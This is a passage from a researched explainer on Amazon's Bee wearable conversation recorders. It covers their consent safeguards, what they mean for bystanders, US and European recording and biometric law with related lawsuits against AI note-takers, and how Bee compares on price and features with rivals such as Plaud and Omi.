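At least one rival company considered a light insufficient. Limitless, which Meta has since bought, told owners of its pendant to keep the white light facing outwards but also required them to notify people and get their consent, according to Liou's *How to Ask for Consent and Let Others Know You Are Recording*.

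### Shutoff after silence

By default, the Pioneer stops recording after 15 minutes of silence. Bee explains how to change this in its troubleshooting guide, under "Bee Pioneer stops capturing by itself", so some customers evidently see the shutoff as a fault.

BGR questioned whether the device would stop recording if it kept picking up voices around its owner. Going by Bee's description, it wouldn't, because silence is what makes it stop. A Pioneer left on a kitchen table at a party could keep recording the guests for hours after its owner has gone to bed, as long as the owner's phone is close enough to receive the data.

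The shutoff is more useful between conversations. Suppose a meeting ends at 11:00 and the wearer then works in silence. Unless the wearer presses the button again, the 15-minute setting will keep a colleague who stops by at 11:20 out of the notes, but not one who comes at 11:10. A 5-minute setting would keep both out.

Amazon says the device turns off if it detects "no sound", but it is unclear what counts as silence. If that is meant literally, a noisy fan could keep the device running. A timer based on speech would avoid this problem. Ethan Sutin, Bee's chief technology officer, told TWiT in February 2025 that the phone ran a small neural network to detect voices, so Bee had the necessary technology. But voices from a television could still keep the device on.

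### Reminders to ask permission

Amazon says Bee prompts users to get permission from call participants "each time a recording is started". This is the only safeguard that could help someone on the other end of a phone call, who will learn about the device if the wearer follows the prompt.

Amazon's launch post mentions only calls when it describes the prompt, so it is uncertain whether the prompt also appears before a conversation in person. Amazon doesn't describe a way for Bee to check that the wearer asked. If the prompt appears in the phone app, someone who starts Frontier from their wrist may not see it until later.

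The timing is a bigger weakness. A wearer who starts recording at 9:00 and talks to ten people without a long pause may get one prompt for all ten. A 5-minute shutoff setting should produce more prompts because the wearer has to restart the device more often, while a 24-hour setting could produce a single prompt for several days of conversations.

People learn to dismiss a message they see many times a day, so more prompts are not always better. A prompt when somebody new starts talking would be more useful than one at every restart.

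### A former Amazon engineer's criticism

Jeff Williams, chief information security officer at Sigma360, says the consent prompt and the light reach the wearer, not the people Bee records. Bishop reported the criticism the day after the launch. Amazon replied by citing its safeguards, including the automatic shutoff and the reminders to ask permission.

Williams is right about the prompt. The criticism of the light is a little too strong, because a person across the table may see it. But that person also has to recognize the device and know what green means, both of which the wearer can look up in the user guide.

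Amazon's reply doesn't answer the main objection. Bystanders learn nothing from the shutoff, and the reminder helps them only if the wearer acts on it. There is a reasonable case for relying on the wearer, who knows who is in the room and can tell them more about the device than they would learn from a light. That works well when the wearer is considerate, but it does little to protect people from a wearer who is careless or wants to record them secretly.

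Dotson (2026), in *Amazon debuts two new AI wearable devices that can listen to conversations*, reported a similar argument from privacy advocates, who say that giving the purchaser control doesn't necessarily give bystanders any. Amazon emphasizes that customers can delete their data, but a bystander has to ask the wearer to do it and trust that they did.

Someone who notices a Bee device can ask the wearer to press the button, then check that the light goes off. This is worth doing before a private conversation, because the wearer could read or forward the notes before deleting them.

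### What happened to Bee's earlier plans?

Before Amazon bought it, Bee had indicated that it would record only people who had consented, according to *Amazon's Acquisition of AI Wearables Company Bee Creates a Buzz* (Shein, 2025), which cites TechCrunch. The Pioneer didn't work that way, and Sutin did not mention any check for consent when telling Magid how the device used other people's speech. Bee may have meant that wearers were responsible for asking, or it may have been describing a feature it hoped to build.

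Bee described several other features that would have helped bystanders, but none was generally available by May 2026, judging by the Pioneer's product page.

| Planned feature | When Bee described it | On the Pioneer page in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording only people who have consented | Before the July 2025 sale | Not mentioned |
| Ignoring what other people say | 2025 | Not mentioned |
| Pausing in places the wearer chooses | February 2025 | Planned for "the future" |
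| Blocking topics the wearer chooses | By May 2026 | Planned for "the future" |
| Processing everything on the phone | February 2025 | In limited testing |

None of these features appears to have arrived with Frontier and Eclipse either.

Bee has planned geofencing, which would pause recording in chosen places, since at least the founders' interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Bee AI*. Sutin said Bee was adding it because some people liked the device but feared getting in trouble for wearing it at work, for instance in a research lab with sensitive projects. Fifteen months later, Bee still listed it as a future feature.

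The delay is surprising because geofencing is one of the easier items on the list. The app already uses the phone's location, so it would only need to compare that location with a list of places. Bee had eight employees when it moved to Amazon, which may explain why other features came first.

Geofencing would have limits. Phone location is often accurate to within about ten meters outdoors and less accurate indoors, so a boundary around a therapist's office might also cover the café next door. The therapist also could not set the boundary and would have to rely on the wearer to do it.

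Topic blocking would be harder to get right, although it sounds more powerful. The software has to process a sentence at least briefly to recognize that it is about someone's health. It could also miss a remark such as "the results came back", which mentions no illness.

The phone-only version was further along in February 2025 than its later status suggests. Sutin told TWiT that Bee had a fully working version that ran five models on an iPhone, even in airplane mode. One was a language model with about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Sutin found it good at summaries but "a little rough" as an assistant. This version would keep bystanders' words off Amazon's servers, but the wearer would still have access to them.

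### How do people react to wearable recorders?

There seem to be no published figures on how often people notice a Bee device or object to it. Both founders told Latent Space that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever asked them to turn it off, which is encouraging, though their experience is unrepresentative. Zollo had worn it around San Francisco and in Italy, and some of the people around Sutin had seen a full demonstration.

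But people who don't recognize the device can't object to it, and those who had just seen a demonstration may not have wanted to offend its inventor. A few users had also told Bee that their partners were uncomfortable at first. Partners have much more at stake than someone the wearer meets once, because the device could record them every day.

In a comment on Meta's camera glasses, a University of Oxford researcher (2026) said that bystanders can either watch for recording devices or trust users to respect their privacy. The researcher argued that watching for devices is nearly impossible because the recording light can be hard to spot and bystanders can't tell exactly what the glasses capture or how Meta processes it. This applies at least as well to Bee, because a microphone picks up speech from every direction, whereas a camera has to point at its subject, which gives people a clue.

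Trust is also an imperfect protection because well-meaning people disagree about what is appropriate. The same researcher found in an earlier paper that norms about sharing video footage depend partly on social class and on whether a person owns a similar device. The finding concerns video, but it suggests that wearers should be cautious about assuming others share their view of Bee. Sutin, for example, found it very hard to imagine objecting if someone nearby wore one.

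Sutin expects people in general to get used to these devices and compares them to Ring's doorbell cameras, which were controversial when they came out. That may well happen, but a doorbell camera stays in one place and records mainly the people who come to the door, while Bee's owner can wear it to dinner. People may also stop complaining about a technology without accepting it, because they think they can't avoid it.

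Siegler, who was very impressed with Frontier, could imagine either every large technology company copying it or a backlash getting such devices "banned everywhere". Magid also liked Bee, but said bystanders' privacy was the biggest concern with this kind of technology and called for rules to make clear what recording devices collect.

Sutin's argument depends partly on what Bee remembers. Sutin told TWiT that people would be more comfortable if they expected an AI to learn only about its owner. In Siegler's experience, though, Frontier also worked out family members' "wants and needs". Laporte started to say that the Pioneer kept no transcript of other people, then corrected himself: "well, I sort of do". Summaries that focus on the wearer leave out some of what others say, but this is weak protection while the transcript still contains their words.

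### Asking aloud

The simplest alternative is for the wearer to ask permission. Limitless suggests a 33-word request that explains why the wearer wants a record and asks whether that is all right. It would take about 13 seconds to say, so 20 requests a day would take less than five minutes.

The social drawbacks are greater. Some people speak less freely when they know they are being recorded, and a junior employee may not dare to refuse a manager in front of colleagues. Limitless also recommends putting the request in the calendar invitation, so that people have time to think and can refuse in private. People who join late need to hear the request too.

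Asking permission works best for meetings, where Bee is also most reliable. It works less well for the passing remarks in Amazon's promotions, such as coffee plans or a mention of dish soap, because the request could take longer than the conversation. Laporte thought Bee was better for not requiring explicit approval before it records. This is convenient for the wearer but worse for people who would have liked to be asked.

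Families and housemates could agree on when the device may be on and review the agreement from time to time. That would be more practical than asking at every meal, though it wouldn't cover guests.

Bee could also make the announcement itself. The device has no speaker, according to Siegler, but the phone does. According to Bee's guide, the phone already beeps when a Pioneer owner holds the button to ask a question. A short spoken notice at the start of each recording would reach people who can't see the light. Many wearers would find it embarrassing, and some would turn it off if Bee let them.

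### Leaving out people who have not agreed

Software could instead remove the words of anyone who hasn't consented. It would compare each voice with the voices of people who have consented and discard any speech that doesn't match. Bee already has much of the technology this requires. Its software compares voices to label speakers, and Sutin told Latent Space that the wearer can teach it the voices of people close to them.

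The difficulty is that recognizing a voice requires a voiceprint, or voice embedding. There are two ways to build the list, with very different consequences:

- **A list of people who agreed** needs saved voiceprints only from them. The software still has to calculate a voiceprint for a stranger to find that it doesn't match, but can delete it immediately.
- **A list of people who refused** needs saved voiceprints from exactly the people who want to be left alone. Anyone who isn't on the list gets recorded.

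The first is much better for privacy, although some laws on voiceprints might apply even to a brief calculation. It should also run on the phone, so that a stranger's words never reach Amazon's servers.

The software would still make errors. If it mistook a stranger for someone on the list 2% of the time, about two of the stranger's 100 remarks at dinner would end up in the transcript. Bee could require a closer match, but would then lose more words from people who had agreed, particularly in noisy places.

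The notes would also become one-sided, because they might keep the wearer's "Sure" but not the question it answered. In other cases, the wearer's reply reveals what a friend said even if the software has deleted the friend's words, as in "I'm so sorry you lost your job."

Limitless once offered a "consent mode" for new voices, but media reports said it was off by default. Irina Raicu, an internet ethics specialist, called this "a troubling signal about respect for privacy" in Santa Clara University's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You* (2024). The default matters because the wearer controls the setting but most of the benefit goes to other people, so many wearers would never turn it on.

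### A signal that is harder to miss

A brighter or flashing light would need little change to Bee's design. The light on Meta's glasses blinks for as long as they record video, and the glasses disable the camera if they detect that someone has covered or damaged the light. By contrast, Fieldy's *LED System Manual* describes a setting that lets owners turn off the light on the company's recording device, so people nearby can't assume that a dark device is off.

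Meta's protection against covering the light would be difficult to copy on a wristband. Glasses are normally uncovered when worn, and a covered camera is of little use, but a microphone can pick up speech through a shirt sleeve. If Frontier stopped recording whenever fabric covered its light, it would stop many times on a winter day. Without that safeguard, the wearer could hide the light by pulling down a sleeve.

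People could hear a beep even when a sleeve covers the device, and repeating it every few minutes would also alert those who arrive late. But it would be irritating at dinner and could disrupt a lecture or a funeral. Beeping only when a new person starts talking would be more bearable. Bee already labels new speakers during a conversation, so it could also use those labels to remind the wearer to ask each new speaker for permission. It wouldn't need to save anyone's voiceprint after the conversation, though a television or a mislabeled speaker would cause some false alarms.

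## When is it legal to record a conversation with Bee?

About a dozen US states require people to ask before recording a conversation. In the rest, people can usually record a conversation they take part in without telling anyone. Legislators wrote most of these rules for phone taps and hidden tape recorders, so it isn't always clear how they apply to a wristband that turns speech into text and deletes the sound. *When the Microphone Lives on Your Face*, an article about smart glasses from the law firm Dickinson Wright, finds no federal statute and almost no state statute written for such devices, so lawyers have to apply older laws on wiretapping, health records, biometrics and labor relations.

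### The federal rule

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a private conversation, whether in person or by phone. Its main exception, one-party consent, allows anyone who takes part in a conversation to record it or let someone else record it (18 U.S.C. § 2511(2)(d)). A Bee wearer who is talking to a friend is a participant, so federal law normally allows the recording.

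The Act protects in-person speech only when the speaker reasonably expects that nobody is intercepting it. Song's Pioneer may have picked up a bus passenger talking about a patient. That passenger would probably have had trouble showing such an expectation was reasonable, since everyone nearby could hear.

The exception doesn't cover someone who records in order to commit a crime or a tort, which is a wrong the victim can sue over. A wearer who records a colleague for blackmail breaks federal law even if they are part of the conversation. Most courts look for a wrongful purpose beyond the recording itself. Otherwise plaintiffs could call almost any unwelcome recording an invasion of privacy, and one-party consent would rarely protect the person recording.

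The maximum prison sentence is five years. Victims can also sue, and a court can award them $10,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater, even if they lost no money.

### How many states require everyone's consent?

States can be stricter than federal law. IAB's *Wiretapping Toolkit* (2024), a guide from the online advertising industry's trade group, lists 14 states that require all-party consent: California, Connecticut, Delaware, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, Nevada, New Hampshire, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Washington. *US Call Recording Laws* (Cross, 2026) counts only 11.

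The counts differ mainly because some states have one rule for phone calls and another for speech in person. In others, the law itself is unclear. These five cause most of the confusion:

| State | Talking in person | Phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | One participant's consent | Everyone's consent, under a civil law |
| Nevada | One participant's consent | Everyone's consent |
| Oregon | The wearer must inform everyone | One participant's consent |
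| Michigan | The statute requires everyone's consent, but an appeals court exempted participants | The same dispute |
| Delaware | Two statutes conflict | The same conflict |

A list of all-party states that covers only phone calls could leave out Oregon, where someone wearing a Frontier at dinner has to tell everyone at the table that they're being recorded. A traveler who doesn't want to study each state's law can treat all 14 as all-party states.

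### California's rule

Section 632 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to intentionally use a recording device to eavesdrop on or record a "confidential communication" without everyone's consent. A conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any participant wants it kept within the group. The definition excludes public gatherings and any other situation in which the participants may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them.

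In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a conversation is confidential if a participant reasonably expected that nobody was overhearing or recording it. The subject doesn't have to be secret, so even a conversation about dish soap in a private kitchen can be confidential.

A first offense can bring a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, jail, or both. Under section 637.2, the person recorded can also sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater, and doesn't need to have lost anything. If a wearer secretly recorded a private lunch with the same friend every week for a year, the friend could claim:

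52 × $5,000 = $260,000

That figure applies only if a court finds every lunch conversation confidential and counts each one as a separate violation. Friends are unlikely to sue over being recorded at lunch, but a former spouse or business partner might.

### Four conversations

In Texas, a one-party consent state, someone wearing a Bee may record a chat with a friend at the friend's home without asking, because the wearer's own consent is enough. This is true even if the friend talks about something intimate, unless the wearer is recording for a purpose such as blackmail.

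In California, the café conversation in which the wearer promises to send Tom a budget would probably not be confidential if they talked at a crowded counter where the next customer could hear every word. At a quiet corner table it probably would be, and the subject makes it more believable that Tom wanted to keep it private. Bee's green light would help the wearer only if Tom saw it and knew what it meant. The wearer might have to prove that, so it would be much easier to ask Tom before recording.

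For a phone call between the Texan wearer and a friend in California, the safe assumption is that California's rule applies. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied that rule to calls with California clients that a brokerage's staff had recorded in Georgia, a one-party state. A separate section, 632.7, covers calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone, even if they aren't confidential. It is especially relevant to Eclipse, which attaches to a mobile phone.

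If the wearer uses headphones, Bee may pick up only the wearer's half of the call. The wearer probably doesn't need anyone's permission to record their own voice, but the notes would be less useful.

Finally, suppose the wearer leaves a Frontier on the kitchen counter and goes out, and two guests start talking about their marriage. The wearer isn't part of that conversation, so their consent doesn't make the recording legal, even in a one-party consent state like Texas. If the wearer left the device there on purpose to hear what the guests would say, this is ordinary eavesdropping.

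A wearer who forgot the device has a better defense, because the federal law covers only intentional interception. Song, who thought a Pioneer was disconnected when handing it to a photographer, could have made that argument. It might be less convincing from someone who had set the silence timer to 24 hours and often left the device behind. Forwarding the transcript could be a separate violation, because the Wiretap Act also forbids disclosing a conversation that you know was illegally intercepted.

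Office software has already caused this kind of accident. After a Zoom call with a venture capital firm in September 2024, the engineer Alex Bilzerian received an automatic transcript from Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and takes notes. The transcript included several hours of the investors' private discussion after the call, according to UC Today's *When the Meeting Ended, Otter Kept Listening* (2026). The investors apologized, but the deal fell through.

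### What Amazon asks of the wearer

Amazon leaves it to the wearer to get consent, with Bee's permission prompt as a reminder. That prompt could come too late if it appears after recording has begun. Epstein Becker Green's *Frances Green and Megan Archibald Co-Author Article in New York Law Journal* describes an influential case, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, in which the court held that consent given after a website had started collecting data wasn't valid. The case wasn't about wearables, but it suggests that a wearer should ask for consent before pressing the button.

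In Washington, Amazon's home state, a clear announcement to everyone counts as obtaining consent, but the recording has to include the announcement. A careful wearer could ask for consent, press the button, then announce the recording again once it has started. Bee deletes the audio, so the transcript would be the only record of the announcement, and Bee Basic provides no transcripts.

The general privacy notice on Bee's website is not much help. Amazon writes, "By using Amazon Services, you are consenting to the practices described," but a dinner guest isn't using Bee. Amazon also says it doesn't knowingly collect personal information from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It is hard to see how that would work at a birthday party, where a Bee device could pick up a dozen children without their parents' knowledge.

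A case about Alexa suggests that courts won't treat bystanders as bound by the owner's agreement. The plaintiffs included people who lived with Alexa devices that someone else had registered. They sued over "false wakes", recordings that start when the device mistakes other speech for its wake word. In an *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington let three of them pursue wiretap claims against Amazon. The judge held that using a device someone else bought doesn't by itself bind a person to the buyer's contract.

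One man lost his claim because he had chosen the device with his wife and authorized her to set it up for both of them. Under Washington law, one woman could sue only over recordings made before the lawsuit began. The judge reasoned that she had implicitly consented to later recordings because she knew the device might record her and kept living with it. The judge set no such cut-off for her federal claim.

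The second limit could help Bee wearers whose families know about the device, though a visitor who has never heard of Bee has not given this kind of consent. The rule is harsh on someone who objects but can't easily move out, and other states may not follow it.

### Does it matter that Bee deletes the audio?

Deleting the audio reduces the harm if somebody breaks into an account, but it probably doesn't make an illegal recording legal. The federal law defines interception as acquiring the contents of a conversation with a device, and nobody has to keep a copy for that definition to apply. In *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, O'Connell, a consultant to wealth management firms, makes the same point about section 631 of California's Penal Code, which forbids outsiders to learn the contents of a call without everyone's consent. O'Connell concludes that transcription is itself the interception.

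Other states' laws have similarly broad wording. The Washington statute in the Alexa case covers devices "designed to record or transmit" a private conversation, and Bee is designed to send speech to a phone and then to the cloud. In Illinois, everyone on a private phone call must agree before someone may "intercept, retain or transcribe" it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

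Wearers have their best argument in California, where section 632 forbids people to "eavesdrop upon or record" a confidential conversation. A participant isn't obviously eavesdropping, so the remaining question is whether Bee records. A wearer could argue that it only takes notes, which anyone may do by hand. A court would probably still consider it recording, because the transcript is meant to capture every word and a server has to hold the sound at least briefly to produce it, but the point is unsettled. The comparison with handwritten notes is slightly stronger for Bee Basic customers, who see only a summary, though the software still transcribes the speech first.

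### Could Amazon be liable as well?

The wearer presses the button, but Amazon's servers process the speech. A lawsuit against Otter.ai may help decide whether a company that processes its users' recordings is an eavesdropper or just supplies a tool.

The case combines four class actions filed in August and September 2025. One plaintiff, Justin Brewer, never had an Otter account, but another participant's Otter bot recorded a call Brewer was on. The first complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), relied on federal and California wiretap and computer-access laws, among others. Otter responded that it acts for the account holder who uses its bot, so it isn't an outsider to the conversation.

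On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi K. Lee allowed the main wiretap claims and an Illinois claim over voice data to proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the plaintiffs could argue that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper because they had plausibly alleged that it kept conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including developing machine-learning models.

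The federal claim survived even though the account holder had consented. According to O'Connell, Lee found it plausible that Otter intercepted the calls for a tortious purpose, which would remove the protection of one-party consent.

Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling in reporting that the court found Otter had acted as an eavesdropper. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The plaintiffs still have to prove them. There seems to have been no later ruling in the case as of early December 2026.

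Lee dismissed the computer-access claims and several privacy claims, mostly with permission to amend them. Plaintiffs who had described their conversations only as "sensitive" lost their invasion-of-privacy claims, while one who described a call with a medical provider kept theirs. Bystanders may therefore have to reveal something about a private conversation to sue over it.

California courts have decided whether a technology company is an outsider to a conversation in two ways. Under the "extension" approach, a company that only supplies a tool is like the maker of a tape recorder, and the customer is the one recording. Under the "capability" approach, the company is an outsider if it could use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does. Judge Susan Illston chose the capability approach in August 2025, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows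 CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). The plaintiff in that case had phoned Domino's, which used another company's AI to take orders.

Amazon's claim that it can't read Bee conversations would help it under both tests. If Bee Private Compute works as Bee's engineers describe, Amazon is more like a toolmaker than Otter is, and it has little ability to use what people say. The plaintiffs' central allegation against Otter, that it trained its models on their words, would be hard to make against Bee.

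This defense has weaknesses. Amazon controls the software and could change it, so a court might decide that Amazon has the capability even if it doesn't use it. The privacy notice on Bee's website allows Amazon to use personal information to develop generative AI, and a plaintiff's lawyer would surely quote it. Encryption also can't replace consent. In the Alexa case, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington focused on whether the person had agreed to the recording, rather than how Amazon stored or processed it afterwards.

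The optional shopping link weakens the defense most. If a friend mentions a stroller and Amazon's store then shows the wearer strollers, Amazon has used that friend's words for its own business. That use resembles the allegations against Otter much more than ordinary note-taking does. Amazon could reduce the risk by limiting suggestions to products the wearer mentions.

A bystander would also have to show that a Bee device actually captured their words. In July 2026, a California federal court rejected a case over Google's Gemini because the plaintiffs had described what the AI could read in their messages but not what it had read, according to Wen, a lawyer who works on class actions. Someone who could show only that they sat near a Bee device would have the same problem. A transcript containing their words would help, but the wearer has the transcript, and Amazon says it can't read it.

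Court rulings in this area are hard to predict. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that early rulings on generative AI and privacy have favored plaintiffs in some cases and defendants in others. Most of these rulings concern calls or online messages, so it is less certain how the same tests would apply to in-person conversations.

A newer case, filed against Granola in July 2026, may be closer to Bee. Granola's note-taking software captures sound directly from the user's computer. No bot appears in the meeting, so other participants have no obvious sign that the software is running. According to Baird Holm, the plaintiff accuses Granola of deliberately designing its product to work without telling everyone. Amazon could answer a similar claim by pointing to Bee's light and permission reminders.

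For now, the wearer faces more legal risk than Amazon in an ordinary case under an all-party consent law, because the wearer chose to record, knew who was there and could have asked for their consent.

### Voiceprints

A separate Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, could cause more trouble for Amazon. It requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects someone's voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. If Bee had collected voiceprints from 10,000 people in Illinois without a release, damages at the lower amount would total $10 million.

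Fireflies.ai, another maker of meeting software, faces several suits under this law. Katelin Cruz joined an online meeting of an Illinois nonprofit on 18 November 2025, where another participant had turned Fireflies on. In a *Class Action Complaint* (2025), Cruz alleges that the software analyzed her voice to tell her apart from the other speakers and attributed statements to her in the transcript. She had no Fireflies account and gave no written consent, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* (2026).

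Ethan Fricker brought a similar case (Top Class Actions, March 2026). As of August 2026, no court had ruled on the merits of the Otter, Fireflies or Granola cases, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, and that still appears to be true.

The central question for Bee is whether it needs a voiceprint to tell speakers apart. If Bee uses voice embeddings, as most such systems do, Amazon could argue that an embedding is just a temporary list of numbers labeled "Speaker 2" and doesn't identify anyone. That argument is weaker if the software recognizes the same person the next day, and Siegler's Frontier learned to name family members who had given no voice samples.

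A California federal court refused to end a suit against Meta before trial, which suggests that plaintiffs may not need to prove that a company used voice data to identify them. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* warns that companies face a real risk of lawsuits if their voice data could identify people, even if they never use it that way. Amazon's encryption could help here too, but only if the court considers what Amazon itself could do with the data.

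Amazon asked an Illinois judge to dismiss a BIPA suit over Alexa, arguing that customers gave informed consent when they set up Voice ID. The judge called it a "close call" but let the case continue, according to Taft's *Amazon Alexa Users’ BIPA Claims Barely Survive Motion to Dismiss*. Amazon could make the same argument about Bee wearers, who provide a voice sample during set-up, but not about bystanders, who never see the app.

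Wearers can't easily get the required consent on their own. Asking aloud may satisfy a wiretap law, but the Illinois law requires a written release, and few people would sign one before a casual conversation.

### At work

An employer can usually restrict recording at work even where state law allows it. UC Today reports that several universities, including the University of Washington and the University of California, Riverside, have banned the notetaker Read AI from their Zoom and Teams meetings. Wearables are harder to control because they don't appear in a list of participants. Clifford Chance advises organizations to take into account covert recorders that look like tie clips or credit cards, a description that fits Eclipse.

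US labor law also limits employers' blanket bans on recording, because it protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, which sometimes involves recording. An employee should read the company's policy before wearing Bee to work, and an employer that wants to restrict such devices should explain why.

Recording for work can also create risks for an employer. Amazon suggests Bee for salespeople who want next steps from a client meeting. O'Connell warns financial advisers that a client could sue the firm directly over an undisclosed recording, and recommends telling clients which tool is in use and letting them decline.

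HIPAA, the federal law on health information, applies to doctors who record patients but not to patients who record their own appointments, though those patients must still follow state consent rules. A doctor would normally need a contract in which the technology provider agrees to protect the data. Bee's product page doesn't advertise such a contract, so clinicians should leave Bee off around patients unless their employer has arranged one.

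### Lawyers and evidence

Conversations between lawyers and clients are usually privileged, meaning the other side in a lawsuit can't demand to see them. This protection depends on confidentiality, so giving an outside company access to a transcript could weaken it. Bee's encryption helps because Amazon isn't supposed to have access. Sending the summary to Gmail or having Alexa read it aloud would make it harder to argue that the conversation stayed confidential. For legal advice, Clifford Chance suggests considering having a lawyer take notes instead.

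Lawyers have less freedom than their clients to record with Bee. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*, secret recording isn't always unethical for lawyers, but it is in states that require all parties' consent, because it is illegal there. Some courts have also ordered disclosure or imposed sanctions even where ethics opinions had not prohibited the recording.

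Outside privileged conversations, a transcript can become important evidence. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist in New Jersey, lost her job in a remote meeting in February 2025. Fireflies then sent her a transcript that included what her colleagues said after she left, including a hope that her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". Waninger sued for sex discrimination in August 2026, Clifford Chance reports. A Bee could create similar evidence if its wearer leaves it in a meeting room or makes a careless remark that ends up in the notes.

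Anyone who expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant transcripts and summaries, because the other side can ask for them. A Bee Basic user in a dispute with an employer should therefore save relevant summaries before the 14-day limit. A court could penalize a wearer who deletes an embarrassing transcript once they expect a lawsuit.

A transcript may also be less useful as evidence than the wearer hopes. California's section 632 generally keeps an illegal recording out of a civil case, except as proof that someone made it illegally. Even if the recording was legal, the transcript has to be accurate, and there is no audio to check it against if the wording is disputed. Someone who was there could testify that the transcript is right, but the other side could call a witness who remembers the conversation differently.

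### Carrying Bee to Europe

Amazon sells the new devices through its US store, so European law matters mainly to travelers. Britain generally lets people record their own conversations for personal use, but in Germany, section 201 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to record someone's private speech without permission, punishable by up to three years in prison. The section refers to recording on a sound medium, so a wearer might argue that a text transcript doesn't count, but relying on that argument would be risky.

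The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, exempts purely personal or household activities. The exemption might cover notes on a family dinner, but it wouldn't cover an American salesperson who uses Bee at a client meeting in Paris. The salesperson's employer would need a legal basis for processing the client's words and would have to tell the client about the processing.

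## How does Bee compare with other conversation recorders?

Bee is cheaper than its main rivals, and its claimed battery life is longer. It also deletes the audio, which is unusual. But it competes with Plaud, which already has millions of customers, and with phone apps that need no extra hardware.

### How big is the market?

Plaud makes small recorders, mainly for people who spend much of the working day in meetings. By 30 September 2026 it had more than 3 million users, according to CoRRiENTE's *AI音声デバイス「Plaud」世界累計ユーザー数が300万人を突破* (2026), a Japanese report on a Plaud press event. It grew from one million users to two million in about nine months, then reached three million in about five more. These totals are cumulative, so they probably include people who have stopped using their recorders.

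CoRRiENTE also reports that the market research firm Euromonitor ranked Plaud first worldwide by number of AI note-taking devices sold in 2025, but does not give the number sold.

In June 2026, Plaud announced annual recurring revenue of $100 million, which is roughly what its current subscriptions would bring in over a year. Its cheapest paid plan costs about $100 a year in the US. If prices elsewhere are similar, Plaud had at most about a million subscribers when it claimed more than two million users. At least half of those users apparently were content with the free plan or had stopped using the device. Amazon may also have difficulty selling Bee Pro.

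Subscriptions matter because the devices make little profit. *$250M/year Granola for plumbers*, an analysis by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates that hardware brings in about half of Plaud's revenue at a gross margin of around 25%. At that margin, a $159 recorder leaves about $40 after production costs. Other companies have also moved toward subscriptions. Omi, which makes a recording pendant, once told customers it had no subscription but now sells an unlimited plan.

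Newcomers can still find customers. Sacra estimates that Pocket, another hardware note-taker, had $27 million in annualized revenue in February 2026, five months after its launch. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *Forget basic transcriptions* that Plaud projected $500 million in sales for the year.

Bee's market share is unknown because Amazon appears to have published no sales figures for it, and there seems to be no reliable total for the whole market.

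### Prices and features

These devices have different purposes. Omi listens all day and produces summaries and to-dos, much like Bee. Friend is an AI companion that comments on its owner's day. Muse Charm is a pocket-sized device for Muse, Meta's AI agent, and note-taking is only one of its functions.

The prices come from Plaud, Omi and Meta themselves, except that Friend's price is from *Friend’s AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price* (Popa, 2026) and the old price of the Limitless pendant is from *Why Meta bought Limitless* (Asplund). Omi's battery figure is from an early press account, *Omi is another AI companion wearable*, and may be out of date.

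| | Bee Frontier | Plaud NotePin | Omi | Friend | Limitless Pendant | Muse Charm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Wristband or clip | Pin or clip | Pendant | Pendant with a speaker | Pendant | Pocket device with a screen |
| Device price | $74.99 | $159 | $89 | $249 | $99, no longer on sale | $299 |
| Free use | Summaries for 14 days | 300 minutes of transcription a month | 1,200 minutes of transcription a month | Memories for 30 days | Unlimited for existing owners | 12 months of mobile service |
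| Paid plan | $11.99 a month or $99 a year | $8.33 or $20 a month, billed annually | Unlimited use, price unconfirmed | $9.99 a month | None | Mobile service, price unannounced |
| Claimed battery life | Up to 7 days | Up to 20 hours of recording | About 3 days | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Up to 24 hours |
| Keeps audio? | No | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Who holds the keys? | The wearer's phone, and Amazon's servers for up to 7 days | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
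| Consent features | Light and permission reminder | Light | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Light, and a rule that owners get consent | Unconfirmed |
| Date of figures | October 2026 | November 2026 | Undated | July 2026 | December 2025 | December 2026 |

Most makers tell buyers little about encryption, as the row on keys shows. Bee also leaves important questions unanswered, but it at least says who can decrypt the notes and for how long.

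Frontier costs less than half as much as the cheapest Plaud, but the better value depends on how much the owner records. Korshakov's estimate for Bee wearers works out to about 137 minutes of speech a day. At that rate, Plaud's free minutes would last about two days each month and Omi's almost nine. Someone who records all day with a Plaud would need its unlimited plan, which brings the first-year cost to $399, compared with $173.99 for Frontier with a year of Bee Pro.

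For someone who records five hours of meetings a month, Plaud costs $159 over two years, since its free plan covers all five hours. Frontier costs $272.99 over the same period if the wearer wants transcripts, because Bee Basic doesn't include them. Omi would be cheaper than either, at $89.

### Plaud's rivals to Eclipse

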